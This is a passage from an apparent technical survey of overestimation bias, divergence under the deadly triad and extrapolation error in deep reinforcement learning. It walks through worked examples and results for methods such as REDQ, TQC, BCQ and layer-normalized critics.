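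Saglam and colleagues' correction uses three critics and replaces the minimum with min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃). If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the result is the lowest of the three values a third of the time and the middle value otherwise. Its bias is −0.28σ, exactly half that of the minimum of two critics.

### Making the bias adjustable

Since neither direction of bias is always better, several algorithms let the researcher set its size. Maxmin Q-learning, the algorithm of Lan and colleagues, does this through the number of critics, N. It is a method for discrete actions, and its target is

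$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a')$$

Lan and colleagues work out the bias for *m* equally good actions with independent errors drawn uniformly from [−τ, τ]:

$$\text{bias} = \gamma\tau\,(1-2t), \qquad t = \prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j}{j+1/N}$$

With N = 1, this is the bias that Thrun and Schwartz calculated for Q-learning. As N grows, it falls toward −γτ. For five actions, the formula gives:

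| Number of critics | Bias, as a multiple of γτ |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 |
| 2 | +0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.60 |

Three critics almost exactly cancel the bias here, but with only two actions, two critics would nearly cancel it. The right number of critics also changes if the actions are not equally good. The agent chooses actions using the minimum of all N estimates.

REDQ, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, separates the size of the bias from the number of critics. It builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used method whose actor chooses actions at random from a learned distribution and receives a bonus for keeping them varied. SAC uses the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does. REDQ trains ten critics and picks two of them at random for each target:

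$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i\in\mathcal{M}} \bar{Q}_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big)$$

Here 𝓜 is the random subset, and the last term is the bonus, weighted by α. Chen and colleagues prove for a table-based version that, if the errors are independent, the expected bias of an update depends only on the size of the subset. With a subset of one critic, this bias is zero or positive, and larger subsets lower it. Adding more critics to the ensemble makes their average less noisy without changing the expected bias.

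This lets REDQ make 20 training updates per environment step, where SAC normally makes one. On Ant, REDQ had a small, nearly constant underestimation, and its error varied little between states. With the same 20 updates, SAC's average error fluctuated during training and differed widely between states. When the target used the minimum of the whole ensemble, as in Maxmin Q-learning, using more than three critics led to a large negative bias and unstable learning. Lan and colleagues had good results with up to nine critics in simple games. A likely reason is that a full maximum over a few actions offsets more of the minimum's bias than a slowly changing actor does.

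A minimum also throws away every estimate but one. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, remove only the highest part of the predictions. In their algorithm, TQC, each critic predicts the distribution of possible returns as 25 quantiles, which are values that divide it into equally likely parts. TQC pools the quantiles of five critics, sorts them from lowest to highest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on, and drops the top few. Each of the K that remain gives one target value:

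$$y_i = r + \gamma\big(z_{(i)}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,K$$

Suppose one critic predicts quantiles of 8, 10 and 12, and another predicts 9, 12 and 18. The average of all six is 11.5, and the lower of the two critics' averages is 10. Dropping the highest of the six quantiles reduces the overall average to 10.2, and dropping the highest two reduces it to 9.75. TQC typically drops about 8% of the quantiles, so it can make fine adjustments to the estimate.

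Kuznetsov and colleagues compared TQC with the minimum and the average of various numbers of critics on a test problem with one state and noisy rewards. TQC could reach the smallest bias and the least variation between actions. On HalfCheetah, TQC's average return was 18,090, compared with 12,410 for SAC and 15,120 for TD3, although they had chosen the number of dropped quantiles separately for each robot. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TQC is sensitive to this number and that the best choice differs between environments.

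Dropping the top quantiles lowers the value estimate even when the critic is accurate, if the returns themselves are random. For normally distributed returns, removing the top two of 25 exact quantiles lowers the average by about 0.16 standard deviations of the return.

### Subtracting a penalty

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, use a formula that covers both the average and the minimum:

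$$Q^{\beta} = \text{mean} - \beta \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed across the critics' estimates. If two critics estimate 50 and 46, the mean is 48 and the standard deviation is 2, so β = 1 gives the minimum, 46, and β = 0 gives the mean. Some algorithms adjust β during training.

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, applies a similar penalty with only one critic. This critic outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for its own training target, and the target is

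$$y = r + \gamma\big(\bar{\mu}(s',a') - \beta\bar{\sigma}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big)$$

Here σ measures how much the target varies because of random rewards, random transitions and changes in the policy, not how much the critics disagree. Özalp argues that critics disagree most about unfamiliar actions, which the agent should explore instead of avoiding.

The best β differed greatly between tasks. These are average scores at the end of training:

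| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 94 | 70 | 54 | 46 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

On Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, the critic overestimated when β was too low. On Swimmer and LunarLander, a high β made it underestimate, and the scores fell. Özalp also built a version that replaced the penalty with the minimum of two critics. The single critic scored higher on eight of nine tasks, but it used the best β and dropout settings found for each task.

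The penalty also makes the agent avoid risk. In a simple navigation task with a circular danger zone, agents trained with a higher β were more likely to go around the zone, though Özalp trained only one agent for each β. The critic's output includes a deduction for risk, so it is lower than the average return even if the critic has learned its targets perfectly.

These algorithms also differ in which estimate the actor tries to raise:

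| Algorithm | Next value in the target | What the actor follows |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | The only critic | The only critic |
| TD3 | Lower of two critics | The first critic |
| SAC | Lower of two critics | Lower of two critics |
| REDQ | Lower of two random critics out of ten | Average of all ten |
| TQC | Pooled quantiles without the highest | Average of all quantiles |
| Stochastic Actor-Critic | Mean minus β standard deviations | Mean minus β standard deviations |

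Kuznetsov and colleagues do not truncate the critics' estimate when updating the actor, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and a second truncation would apply the correction twice. TD3 likewise updates its actor using the first critic alone, without a minimum. That critic learned from targets that use the minimum, so its estimates already contain the resulting bias.

### Whether well-regularized critics need the minimum

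Taking the minimum limits the effect of errors after they occur. Another approach is to train a network that makes smaller errors. Nauman and colleagues tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated tasks. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control suite, which mostly tests movement, and seven from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. The versions combined corrections for overestimation, such as the minimum, with general methods for stabilizing neural networks. One of these methods is layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard range.

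Layer normalization reduced overestimation more than the minimum did. Once a network had this kind of regularization, adding the minimum or a similar correction often lowered the agent's score. The minimum worked well on movement tasks in the DeepMind suite but made performance much worse on MetaWorld. Layer normalization also did poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked better. No single regularizer could replace the minimum on every task.

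Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, replaced the minimum in the target with the average of the critics. Their algorithm, BRO, uses a critic of about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size for SAC. It combines layer normalization with weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, and periodic resets of the whole network. Restoring the minimum was one of the three most damaging changes they tried, along with shrinking the critic and cutting updates per step from ten to one. BRO also has a second actor for exploration, which follows a deliberately high value estimate.

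Other results show that taking the minimum still helps in many agents. Döring and colleagues tested SAC with quantile critics on MuJoCo robots in 2025, and the clipped version performed far better than a single critic, unclipped double Q-learning and their own ADDQ. Özalp's critic had layer normalization and dropout, yet with β = 0 it still overestimated on several tasks. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that layer normalization and four other critic regularizers did little for SAC's performance when the actor was very small.

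Papers from 2026 do not agree on a replacement for clipped double Q-learning. *VaDar* (2026) describes taking the minimum or average of an ensemble as the standard remedy, and uses ten critics by default. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) replaces SAC's minimum with a mixture of the minimum and the maximum, because the minimum can make the critic too conservative. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a new kind of pessimism to SAC, TD3 and DDPG.

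The design of the network can matter much more than the choice between a minimum and an average. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues ran BRO with three kinds of network on tasks where a simulated dog has to stand or move. The average estimate was 58 with BRO's own design, 154 with spectral normalization and about 120,000 with a plain network, although the rewards of an episode can total at most 1,000. The final returns were 764, 74 and 167, respectively. The bias from a few noisy estimates is far too small to explain a value of 120,000, which probably comes from estimates that keep raising their own targets.

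## Divergence under the deadly triad

When an update raises a critic's estimate for one state, it can also raise the estimate for the next state, which is used to compute the target. If the target rises more than the estimate being trained, the gap between them widens and the following update is larger. When this growth continues unchecked, it is called divergence. It can happen without noise or a maximum over actions, so it is a separate source of error from maximization bias.

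Divergence becomes possible when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation lets an update to one state's value change the values of other states, bootstrapping puts these values into the targets, and off-policy data can leave out the transitions that would correct their errors. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook. DQN, TD3 and SAC all combine these three elements.

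### Two states and one parameter

The simplest example comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State *s*₁ leads to *s*₂, *s*₂ leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The critic has a single parameter, *w*, and outputs *w* for *s*₁ and 2*w* for *s*₂, so it is exactly right when *w* = 0.

A TD update changes *w* by the step size α, times the TD error, times the amount by which the output changes per unit of *w*. That amount is 1 in *s*₁ and 2 in *s*₂. Suppose the data contain only the transition from *s*₁ to *s*₂. The target is γ · 2*w* and the output is *w*, so each update makes the change

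$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If γ is above 0.5, each update has the same sign as *w* and pushes it further from 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every update multiplies *w* by 1.098. Starting from 1, *w* is about 2.5 after 10 updates, 107 after 50 and 11,500 after 100. Starting from −1, it would reach about −11,500 after 100 updates, so divergence can also produce extreme underestimates.

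The missing transition, from *s*₂ to itself, would correct the error. Its update is −4α(1 − γ)*w*, which multiplies *w* by 0.996. At γ = 0.99, about 24 of these updates cancel one update on *s*₁, so *s*₂ needs about 96% of the updates to prevent divergence. An agent that follows the policy stays in *s*₂ forever and makes more than enough of these updates, but off-policy data may contain too few. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the case where *s*₂ gets only 1%. The estimates then move away from the correct solution, *w* = 0, even though the critic can represent it perfectly.

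### Why removing one ingredient helps

If a table replaces the shared parameter, updating only *s*₁ moves its entry to 0.99 times the entry for *s*₂. With starting values of 1 and 2, the entry for *s*₁ settles at 1.98, which is wrong but stable. If Monte Carlo returns replace bootstrapping, the target is always 0, and each update shrinks *w* by 10%.

On-policy data make TD learning stable for any linear critic, as Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain. A short version of the argument uses an inequality from Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Set all rewards to zero, so that the correct parameters are zero, and let *V* and *V′* be the critic's outputs for the current and next states. With a small step size, an average update changes the squared length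 of the parameter vector by

$$2\alpha\,\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V V'] - \mathbb{E}[V^2]\big)$$

The product *VV′* is never larger than the average of *V*² and *V′*². In the long run, an on-policy agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so *V*² and *V′*² have the same average. The bracket is therefore at most −(1 − γ)E[*V*²], and the parameters shrink toward the solution. With off-policy data, *V′* can be consistently larger than *V*. In the two-state example, the bracket is (2γ − 1)*w*², which is positive when γ > 1/2. Nonzero rewards move the solution, but the same argument applies to the distance from it.

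Baird published a larger counterexample in 1995. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy the critic evaluates, while the data sample all six equally often. The policy would spend nearly all its time in the inner state, but that state receives only a sixth of the updates. The parameters of a linear critic grow without limit. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that also used bootstrapping and function approximation but learned from games played by its own current policy.

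The survey's claim that any two of the three ingredients are safe together holds in the standard linear setting but not for neural networks in general. Gallici and colleagues separate the instability into an off-policy part and a nonlinear part, and the nonlinear part can destabilize training even with on-policy data.

The full triad doesn't always cause divergence. Meyn (2024) proved that linear Q-learning stays bounded if the agent gathers its own data by usually favoring actions with high estimates, exploring a little, and adjusting how strongly it favors those actions as the parameters grow. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on Meyn's proof. Baird's example uses fixed sampling, so it doesn't contradict Meyn's result. But the proof only bounds the parameters, and the estimates can still be inaccurate.

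### Soft divergence in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested how often divergence occurs in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, using four kinds of target, three lengths of multi-step return, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times per game, more than 57,000 runs in total. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, too short for top scores but long enough to see how the value estimates behaved.

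With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, as in the 2016 Atari experiments, true values must lie between −100 and 100, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the largest absolute action value at intervals during training and called anything over 100 soft divergence, even if the estimate later stopped growing.

Comparing the four targets separates the effect of overestimation from the effect of using a target network. Inverse double Q-learning swaps the roles of the two networks in Double DQN, so it reduces overestimation but still takes the value from the network being trained.

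| Target | Network that picks the next action | Network that values it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online | Online | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Online | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Target | Target | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Online | Target | About 10% |

Reducing overestimation cut the divergence rate by nearly half, even when the bootstrap value did not come from a target network. This suggests that maximization bias and divergence reinforce each other, because the maximum raises an estimate and shared parameters carry the increase into later targets. Taking the bootstrap value from a target network reduced the rate further.

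Soft divergence was also much less common with longer returns. It occurred in 94% of Q-learning runs with one-step targets, compared with 21% when the target included ten steps of actual rewards before bootstrapping. Prioritized replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often, made the data more off-policy and the estimates less stable. For Q-learning, the rate of soft divergence rose from 52% with uniform sampling to 77% with the strongest prioritization. For double Q-learning, it rose from 2% to 23%.

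Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable because their extra capacity might make them behave more like a table. With Q-learning, however, the divergence rate was 53% for the smallest networks and 67% for larger ones. With double Q-learning, it stayed near 10% at every size. The larger networks still played better.

Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, and no run produced values too large for the computer to represent. The two-state example behaves similarly if the critic has a second trainable parameter, *u*, and outputs *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*). The values first grow and then converge to 0. As *w* grows, the updates also raise *u*, which brings the ratio of the two outputs closer to 1. Once the next value is only slightly larger than the current one, discounting shrinks both.

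Runs with soft divergence tended to have lower scores. But in some Q-learning runs the agent played reasonably well despite values around 1,000, probably because these values preserved the ranking of the actions. The best single combination of settings was ordinary Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling.

### Reading a single checkpoint

If a saved checkpoint of an Atari critic outputs 40,000, that number can't be an expected return, but the run may still recover, and the critic may still rank the actions well. An output of 40 is harder to interpret because it is within the possible range. The policy might actually earn 5, and the estimates could be rising toward a million or coming back down. Several checkpoints in a row would show the direction, and measured returns would show the size of the error.

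The same check works for other tasks once we know the smallest and largest possible rewards. Hoppe and Toussaint (2020), in *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning*, give the range of possible values as

$$\Big[\min\Big(r_{\min}, \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\Big),\; \max\Big(r_{\max}, \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\Big]$$

If every reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, the range is −100 to −1, so even an output of +3 is impossible.

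Hoppe and Toussaint also trained a small critic on every combination of four transitions between three states, using ten random seeds for each. Estimates were almost perfect for transitions straight into a terminal state, where the target is just the reward. They varied most across seeds when the transitions formed a loop with no path to a terminal state, because every target then depended on another estimate. Retraining a critic with a new seed can therefore expose unreliable values that look plausible in a single checkpoint.

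### Target networks and longer returns

In the two-state example, a target network slows divergence but doesn't stop it. While the target network holds *w* at 1, the online parameter moves toward 1.98. Once 1.98 is copied into the target network, the online parameter moves toward 3.92. If the online parameter has time to converge before each copy, *w* is about 926 after ten copies.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove that off-policy learning with a linear critic can converge if the target network changes slowly enough, a penalty pulls the parameters toward zero, and a fixed limit keeps them from becoming too large. The critic then converges to the solution of a penalized problem. They also prove a bound on how far this solution can be from the true values. Ordinary off-policy TD has no such bound when the critic cannot represent the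 true values exactly.

The penalty can make the critic much less accurate. With a penalty of strength *c*, the two-state critic's online parameter moves toward 1.98/(1 + *c*) times the target copy, so the values shrink only if *c* is above 0.98. Even with a fixed, correct target of 10, a penalty this strong would reduce the output to about 5.

Multi-step targets reduce the weight of the next estimate from γ to γⁿ, where *n* is the number of actual rewards in the target. The growth term in the example becomes 2γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, it falls from 0.98 with one step to 0.81 with ten, and becomes negative only at 69 steps. Ten-step returns helped much more than this on Atari, where the critics were not designed to diverge. Longer returns also have more variance, and those from a replay buffer contain rewards that an older policy earned. Hoppe and Toussaint cite evidence that uncorrected multi-step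 returns can work well despite little theoretical support.

### Gradient and emphatic methods

Baird proposed Bellman residual minimization as a remedy. In the two-state example, the one-step error is 0.98*w*, so minimizing it moves *w* toward 0. But the method can produce low Bellman error while value error stays high, as in the MuJoCo tests of Fujimoto and colleagues. If the next state is random, the method also needs two independent samples of it.

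Gradient TD methods minimize the part of the Bellman error that the critic's features can represent. They converge with suitable step sizes, but Sutton and colleagues point out that they need a second set of parameters with its own step size, which has to be tuned for each problem. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have rarely used these methods in deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, their paper, extends the methods to multi-step targets for neural networks, partly because one-step versions are slow to pass rewards back to earlier states.

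A method that is guaranteed to converge can also still be inaccurate after a limited amount of training. *R-GTD* (2026) tested several stable methods on Baird's counterexample and measured the distance between the learned and correct parameters over 30 runs. The average final distance was 1.58 for GTD2, an established gradient method, and 0.73 for the best version of R-GTD, which adds a regularization term.

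Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, reweights the usual update to favor states that the policy under evaluation would often reach from the states in the data. If the two-state data contain both transitions equally often and γ = 0.99, *s*₂ receives 199 times the weight of *s*₁. This is 99.5% of the total, above the 96% that stability requires. No weighting can help if the data never include the transition from *s*₂.

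Uneven weights can make learning noisy or slow. In *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017) compared emphatic TD with ordinary TD on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. Emphatic TD reached a lower final error but learned significantly more slowly from off-policy data.

### Layer normalization

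The two-state critic diverges because the feature for *s*₂ is twice as large as the one for *s*₁. Layer normalization limits such differences by rescaling the features of every state. Gallici and colleagues show why this helps. For any values of *V* and *V′*,

$$\gamma V V' - V^2 \le \left(\frac{\gamma V'}{2}\right)^2$$

Stability requires the left side to be negative. Normalized features have length at most 1, which limits *V′* relative to the size of the final layer's parameters, wherever the data come from. At γ = 0.99, the right side is then at most about 0.245 times the squared length of those parameters, so a modest penalty on them can cancel it. If the network is also wide enough, the nonlinear part of the instability becomes small, and TD learning converges without a target network or replay buffer.

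This proof concerns a simplified network with bounded parameters and shrinking step sizes. It guarantees that the updates converge, but they may converge to the wrong values. On Baird's counterexample, layer normalization removed most of the divergence, and a small penalty removed the rest. Gallici and colleagues needed no penalty in any other environment they tested.

PQN, a version of Q-learning without a target network or a large replay buffer, builds on these results. It collects fresh data from many copies of the environment in parallel. It exceeded human scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. Layer normalization clearly improved its results on a sample of ten games, but so did multi-step targets, and fresh data make the learning less off-policy. PQN's stability therefore doesn't come from normalization alone.

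### Bounded outputs

Another approach is to prevent the critic from outputting impossible values. A categorical critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of returns, such as 51 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100, and its estimate is the average of those returns weighted by their probabilities. Training moves any target outside the range to the nearest end. The estimate can't leave the range, so a runaway increase stops at the maximum.

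Restricting a critic's outputs to a fixed range limits the damage from divergence, but it also hides the usual warning sign, which is very large values. If the range ends at 100, a critic that would otherwise have reached a million might output 98 in most states, and a check for values above 100 would find nothing wrong. Checking whether probability is concentrated at one end of the range, or comparing the outputs with measured returns, is more informative. The range can also cause errors, because if it ends at 10 and the policy earns 30, the critic has to underestimate.

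### Many updates per environment step

Researchers often increase the number of training updates per environment step to learn more from each interaction. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) show that this can cause divergence in SAC, even though it has two critics and target networks. In an extreme test, they collected 1,000 random transitions and performed up to 100,000 updates before adding any new data. The critics' average estimates grew enormously, even for states and actions in the training data. Agents that received more of these initial updates took longer to start learning, but the damage was not always permanent.

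Hussing and colleagues suspect that the growth starts with overestimated actions outside the data, and that the Adam optimizer then amplifies their effect because it carries momentum from earlier updates. Keeping the actor close to actions in the buffer greatly reduced the divergence, which supports this explanation, though some divergence remained. Weight decay and dropout also helped only in part. In ordinary training on a humanoid running task, with 32 updates per step, the estimates of different runs diverged at quite different times, so estimates that were stable early in training could still diverge later.

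Scaling the critic's last hidden features to length 1 removed the divergence in the extreme test. Across 15 simulated control tasks, this normalization with 8 updates per step had about the same average score as periodic network resets with 32. Performance still fell slightly when the normalized version used 32 updates, and resetting the actor recovered much of the loss. On a hopping task, a single normalized critic did better than two, probably because taking the minimum of two estimates was too pessimistic, but in some other environments a single critic was unstable. The minimum and the normalization therefore seem to address different problems.

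Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, examined how soon divergence becomes visible. They trained large critics without normalization in 612 runs of SAC and TD3, and a program stopped any run whose loss or values exploded. On the robot Walker2d, with four updates per step, it stopped 31 of 64 SAC runs within 80,000 environment steps, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

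The growth rate of the estimates between steps 5,000 and 15,000 gave early warning of failure. When Bu and colleagues compared pairs of runs, the program stopped the run with faster early growth first in 78% of pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At step 15,000, the estimates in the runs that later failed were typically still less than 1% of the size they reached when the program stopped them. For TD3, however, early growth predicted no better than chance which run would be stopped first.

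The program stopped some Walker2d runs before the full 80,000 steps. Over half of the runs that finished ended with values at least as high as the lowest value at which the program had stopped a run, so finishing was weak evidence of a sound critic. Nobody knows how many of the stopped runs would have recovered, as many of the Atari critics did.

Bu and colleagues then repeated the Walker2d test with 32 new seeds, training with and without layer normalization on each. The program stopped 17 of the runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. But among the 15 seeds where neither run was stopped, the median return was 85 with normalization and 252 without it. Both medians are far below what TD3 earned on Walker2d after a million steps, so the lower return with normalization may reflect slower early learning rather than a worse final policy.

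## Extrapolation error when learning from a fixed dataset

In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of logged transitions and never acts during training. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in medicine or on a physical robot. But the agent cannot correct its critic's mistakes by trying the actions that the critic overvalues.

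For a transition from *s* to *s′* in the dataset, the training target is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which includes the network's value estimate for the policy's action in *s′*. If the dataset doesn't contain that action in that state, the estimate depends only on what the network learned from other state-action pairs. If the estimate is too high, the policy shifts toward the action, and the inflated value enters the target for *s*.

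Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, illustrate this with a state where the data contain only one of three actions. If the critic outputs 5 for that action and 3 and 9 for the others, the maximum is 9. An online agent would try the third action, get a return below 9 and lower the estimate. An offline agent can't try it, so it keeps the 9 and trains other values toward it.

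Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes:

- Absent data: the dataset has no transitions near the state and action in question, so the estimate can be wrong by any amount.
- Model bias: outcomes are random, and the few in the dataset do not reflect the true probabilities.
- Training mismatch: the training loss gives most weight to common transitions in the dataset, so the critic may fit poorly where the current policy goes.

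Reweighting the loss toward the current policy can reduce the mismatch, but it can't supply missing transitions. Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but it tends to cause overestimation because the policy favors actions with high value estimates.

### Two agents with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that TD3 improved on, with three kinds of fixed data from the simulated robot Hopper. In the "final buffer" test, they trained one DDPG agent for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, then trained a new agent on everything the first had recorded. In the "imitation" test, the new agent learned from a million transitions recorded from a fully trained expert.

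In the "concurrent" test, two agents with the same algorithm trained side by side. Only one acted, but both learned from its replay buffer, so they had the same data throughout.

In every trial, the agent that didn't act performed much worse than the one that did. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the acting agent's stayed steady. Poor data can't explain the gap, because the same data were good enough for the acting agent. DDPG's general tendency to overestimate can't fully explain it either, since both agents used DDPG. The data included the results of the acting agent's preferred actions, but the other agent started with a different policy and preferred different actions, whose results were missing from the data.

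The final-buffer agent's estimates were also unstable, despite its varied data. The imitation agent soon switched from the expert's actions to others that its critic overvalued, and its estimates diverged. The risk of overvaluing actions is especially high with expert data because they contain few bad actions.

DDPG can succeed on fixed data if the data cover enough of the task. It learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-joint arm from 5,000 steps of random actions. In these small tasks, random actions reach most of the relevant situations.

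### A critic that is right about a different process

When a table stores the values, we can say exactly what Q-learning learns from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues define a new decision process, which we can call the batch process. It has the same states and actions as the real one, but its transition probabilities are the frequencies in the dataset:

$$p_{\mathcal{B}}(s' \mid s,a) = N(s,a,s') \,/\, N(s,a)$$

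Here N(s, a) is the number of times action *a* appears in state *s* in the dataset, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to *s′*. If action *a* never appears in state *s* in the dataset, taking it there in the batch process ends the episode with a reward equal to the initial table entry for Q(s, a). Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal values of this batch process (their Theorem 1).

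The three-state chain shows how different the two processes can be. Suppose the dataset contains one episode, in which the agent goes down from S1, S2 and S3 and receives the reward of 1. The entries for going up start at 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4, and training never changes them. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges to these values:

| State and action | In the dataset | Critic's output | Q* in the real chain |
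|---|---|---|---|
| S1, up | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| S1, down | Yes | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| S2, up | No | 1.2 | 0.729 |
| S2, down | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S3, up | No | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| S3, down | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Every output is correct for the batch process, where going up from S2 ends the episode with a reward of 1.2. The TD error is zero on every transition in the dataset. In the real chain, however, the greedy agent goes down from S1 to S2 and back up to S1 forever. Its return is 0, while the critic's output for the start is 1.08.

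For any policy, the value error Δ in such a table follows a recursive equation. With the sign convention used for value error earlier, it is:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(p_{\mathcal{B}} - p\big)\big(r + \gamma V_{\mathcal{B}}(s')\big) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p\,V_\Delta(s')$$

Here *p* is the real transition probability, V_𝓑 is the policy's value in the batch process, and V_Δ is the average value error of the policy's next action. In the example, going up from S2 has a one-step error of 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.228. The agent repeats this error every second step, so the discounted errors add up to 0.228 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.2, the entire value the critic assigns to the action.

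If the untried entries had started at 0, the critic would have learned the right values for going down and the agent would have reached the reward. But 0 is not a safe starting value in every task. If every step gives a reward of −1, an untried action with a value of 0 looks better than any action in the data.

Errors can also arise when transition frequencies in the dataset differ from the true probabilities. Suppose an action earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise earns 0, so its expected value is 1. If the dataset contains five attempts and two of them earned 10, the action's value under the dataset's frequencies is 4, and more training on the same data won't change that.

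The theorem doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because training also changes their outputs for untried actions.

### Restricting the choice to familiar actions

When the learned values are stored in a table, one remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the dataset contains for the next state. In the chain, this removes the 1.2 from the target and gives S1 its correct value of 0.81. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are not random and the dataset has no gaps within its episodes, this method finds the best policy that uses only actions from the dataset. From any state in the dataset, that policy is at least as good as the policy that collected the data.

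The restricted method can also combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one episode goes down from S1 and then up twice, earning nothing, and another starts in S2 and goes down twice to the reward. The method learns to go down from S1 all the way to the reward, although no single episode in the data does so.

With continuous actions, the data rarely contain the same action twice, so the restriction has to allow similar ones. BCQ (Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning), the deep version, chooses an action in three steps:

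1. A generative model, trained to reproduce the logged actions for each state, proposes several candidates.
2. A second network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ.
3. The critic picks the candidate with the highest estimate.

BCQ imitates the data when it has one candidate and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and a large Φ. To compute the target, it scores each candidate by a weighted average of two critics' estimates, with more weight on the lower. For example, if the estimates are 46 and 50 and the lower one has a weight of 0.75, the score is 47.

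BCQ matched or exceeded the policy that collected the data in all the MuJoCo tests, and its value estimates were stable. It also clearly outperformed an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, after training on 100,000 of that expert's transitions. On clean expert data, plain imitation did better than BCQ.

When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on expert data, the agent's performance fell and its value estimates became less stable. This is fairly direct evidence that distance from the data causes the problem. They also trained a policy to choose actions for which an ensemble of four or ten critics gave similar values. This stabilized the value estimates but did not keep the agent close to the expert's actions, which suggests that critics can give similar values for actions absent from their training data.

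BCQ still relies on its generative model to generate familiar actions. With slightly different settings, BCQ's estimates sometimes became unstable late in training on HalfCheetah, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the model was generating unfamiliar actions. Researchers still use the method of generating candidate actions and ranking them with a critic. *VGAS* (2026), a study of robots that follow language instructions, cites BCQ as the standard example of this method.

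### Learning only from logged actions

A critic can avoid unseen actions during training if its target uses the next action in the log, as SARSA does. It then learns the value of the policy that collected the data. Gulcehre and colleagues trained critics this way on Atari games and made the policy greedy only at deployment. A greedy policy still compares the estimates of all actions, including unseen ones, so they added a training term that ranks logged actions from successful episodes above the rest. The full method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude.

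Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, goes further by learning the value of better-than-average logged actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a state value V and an action value Q with two losses:

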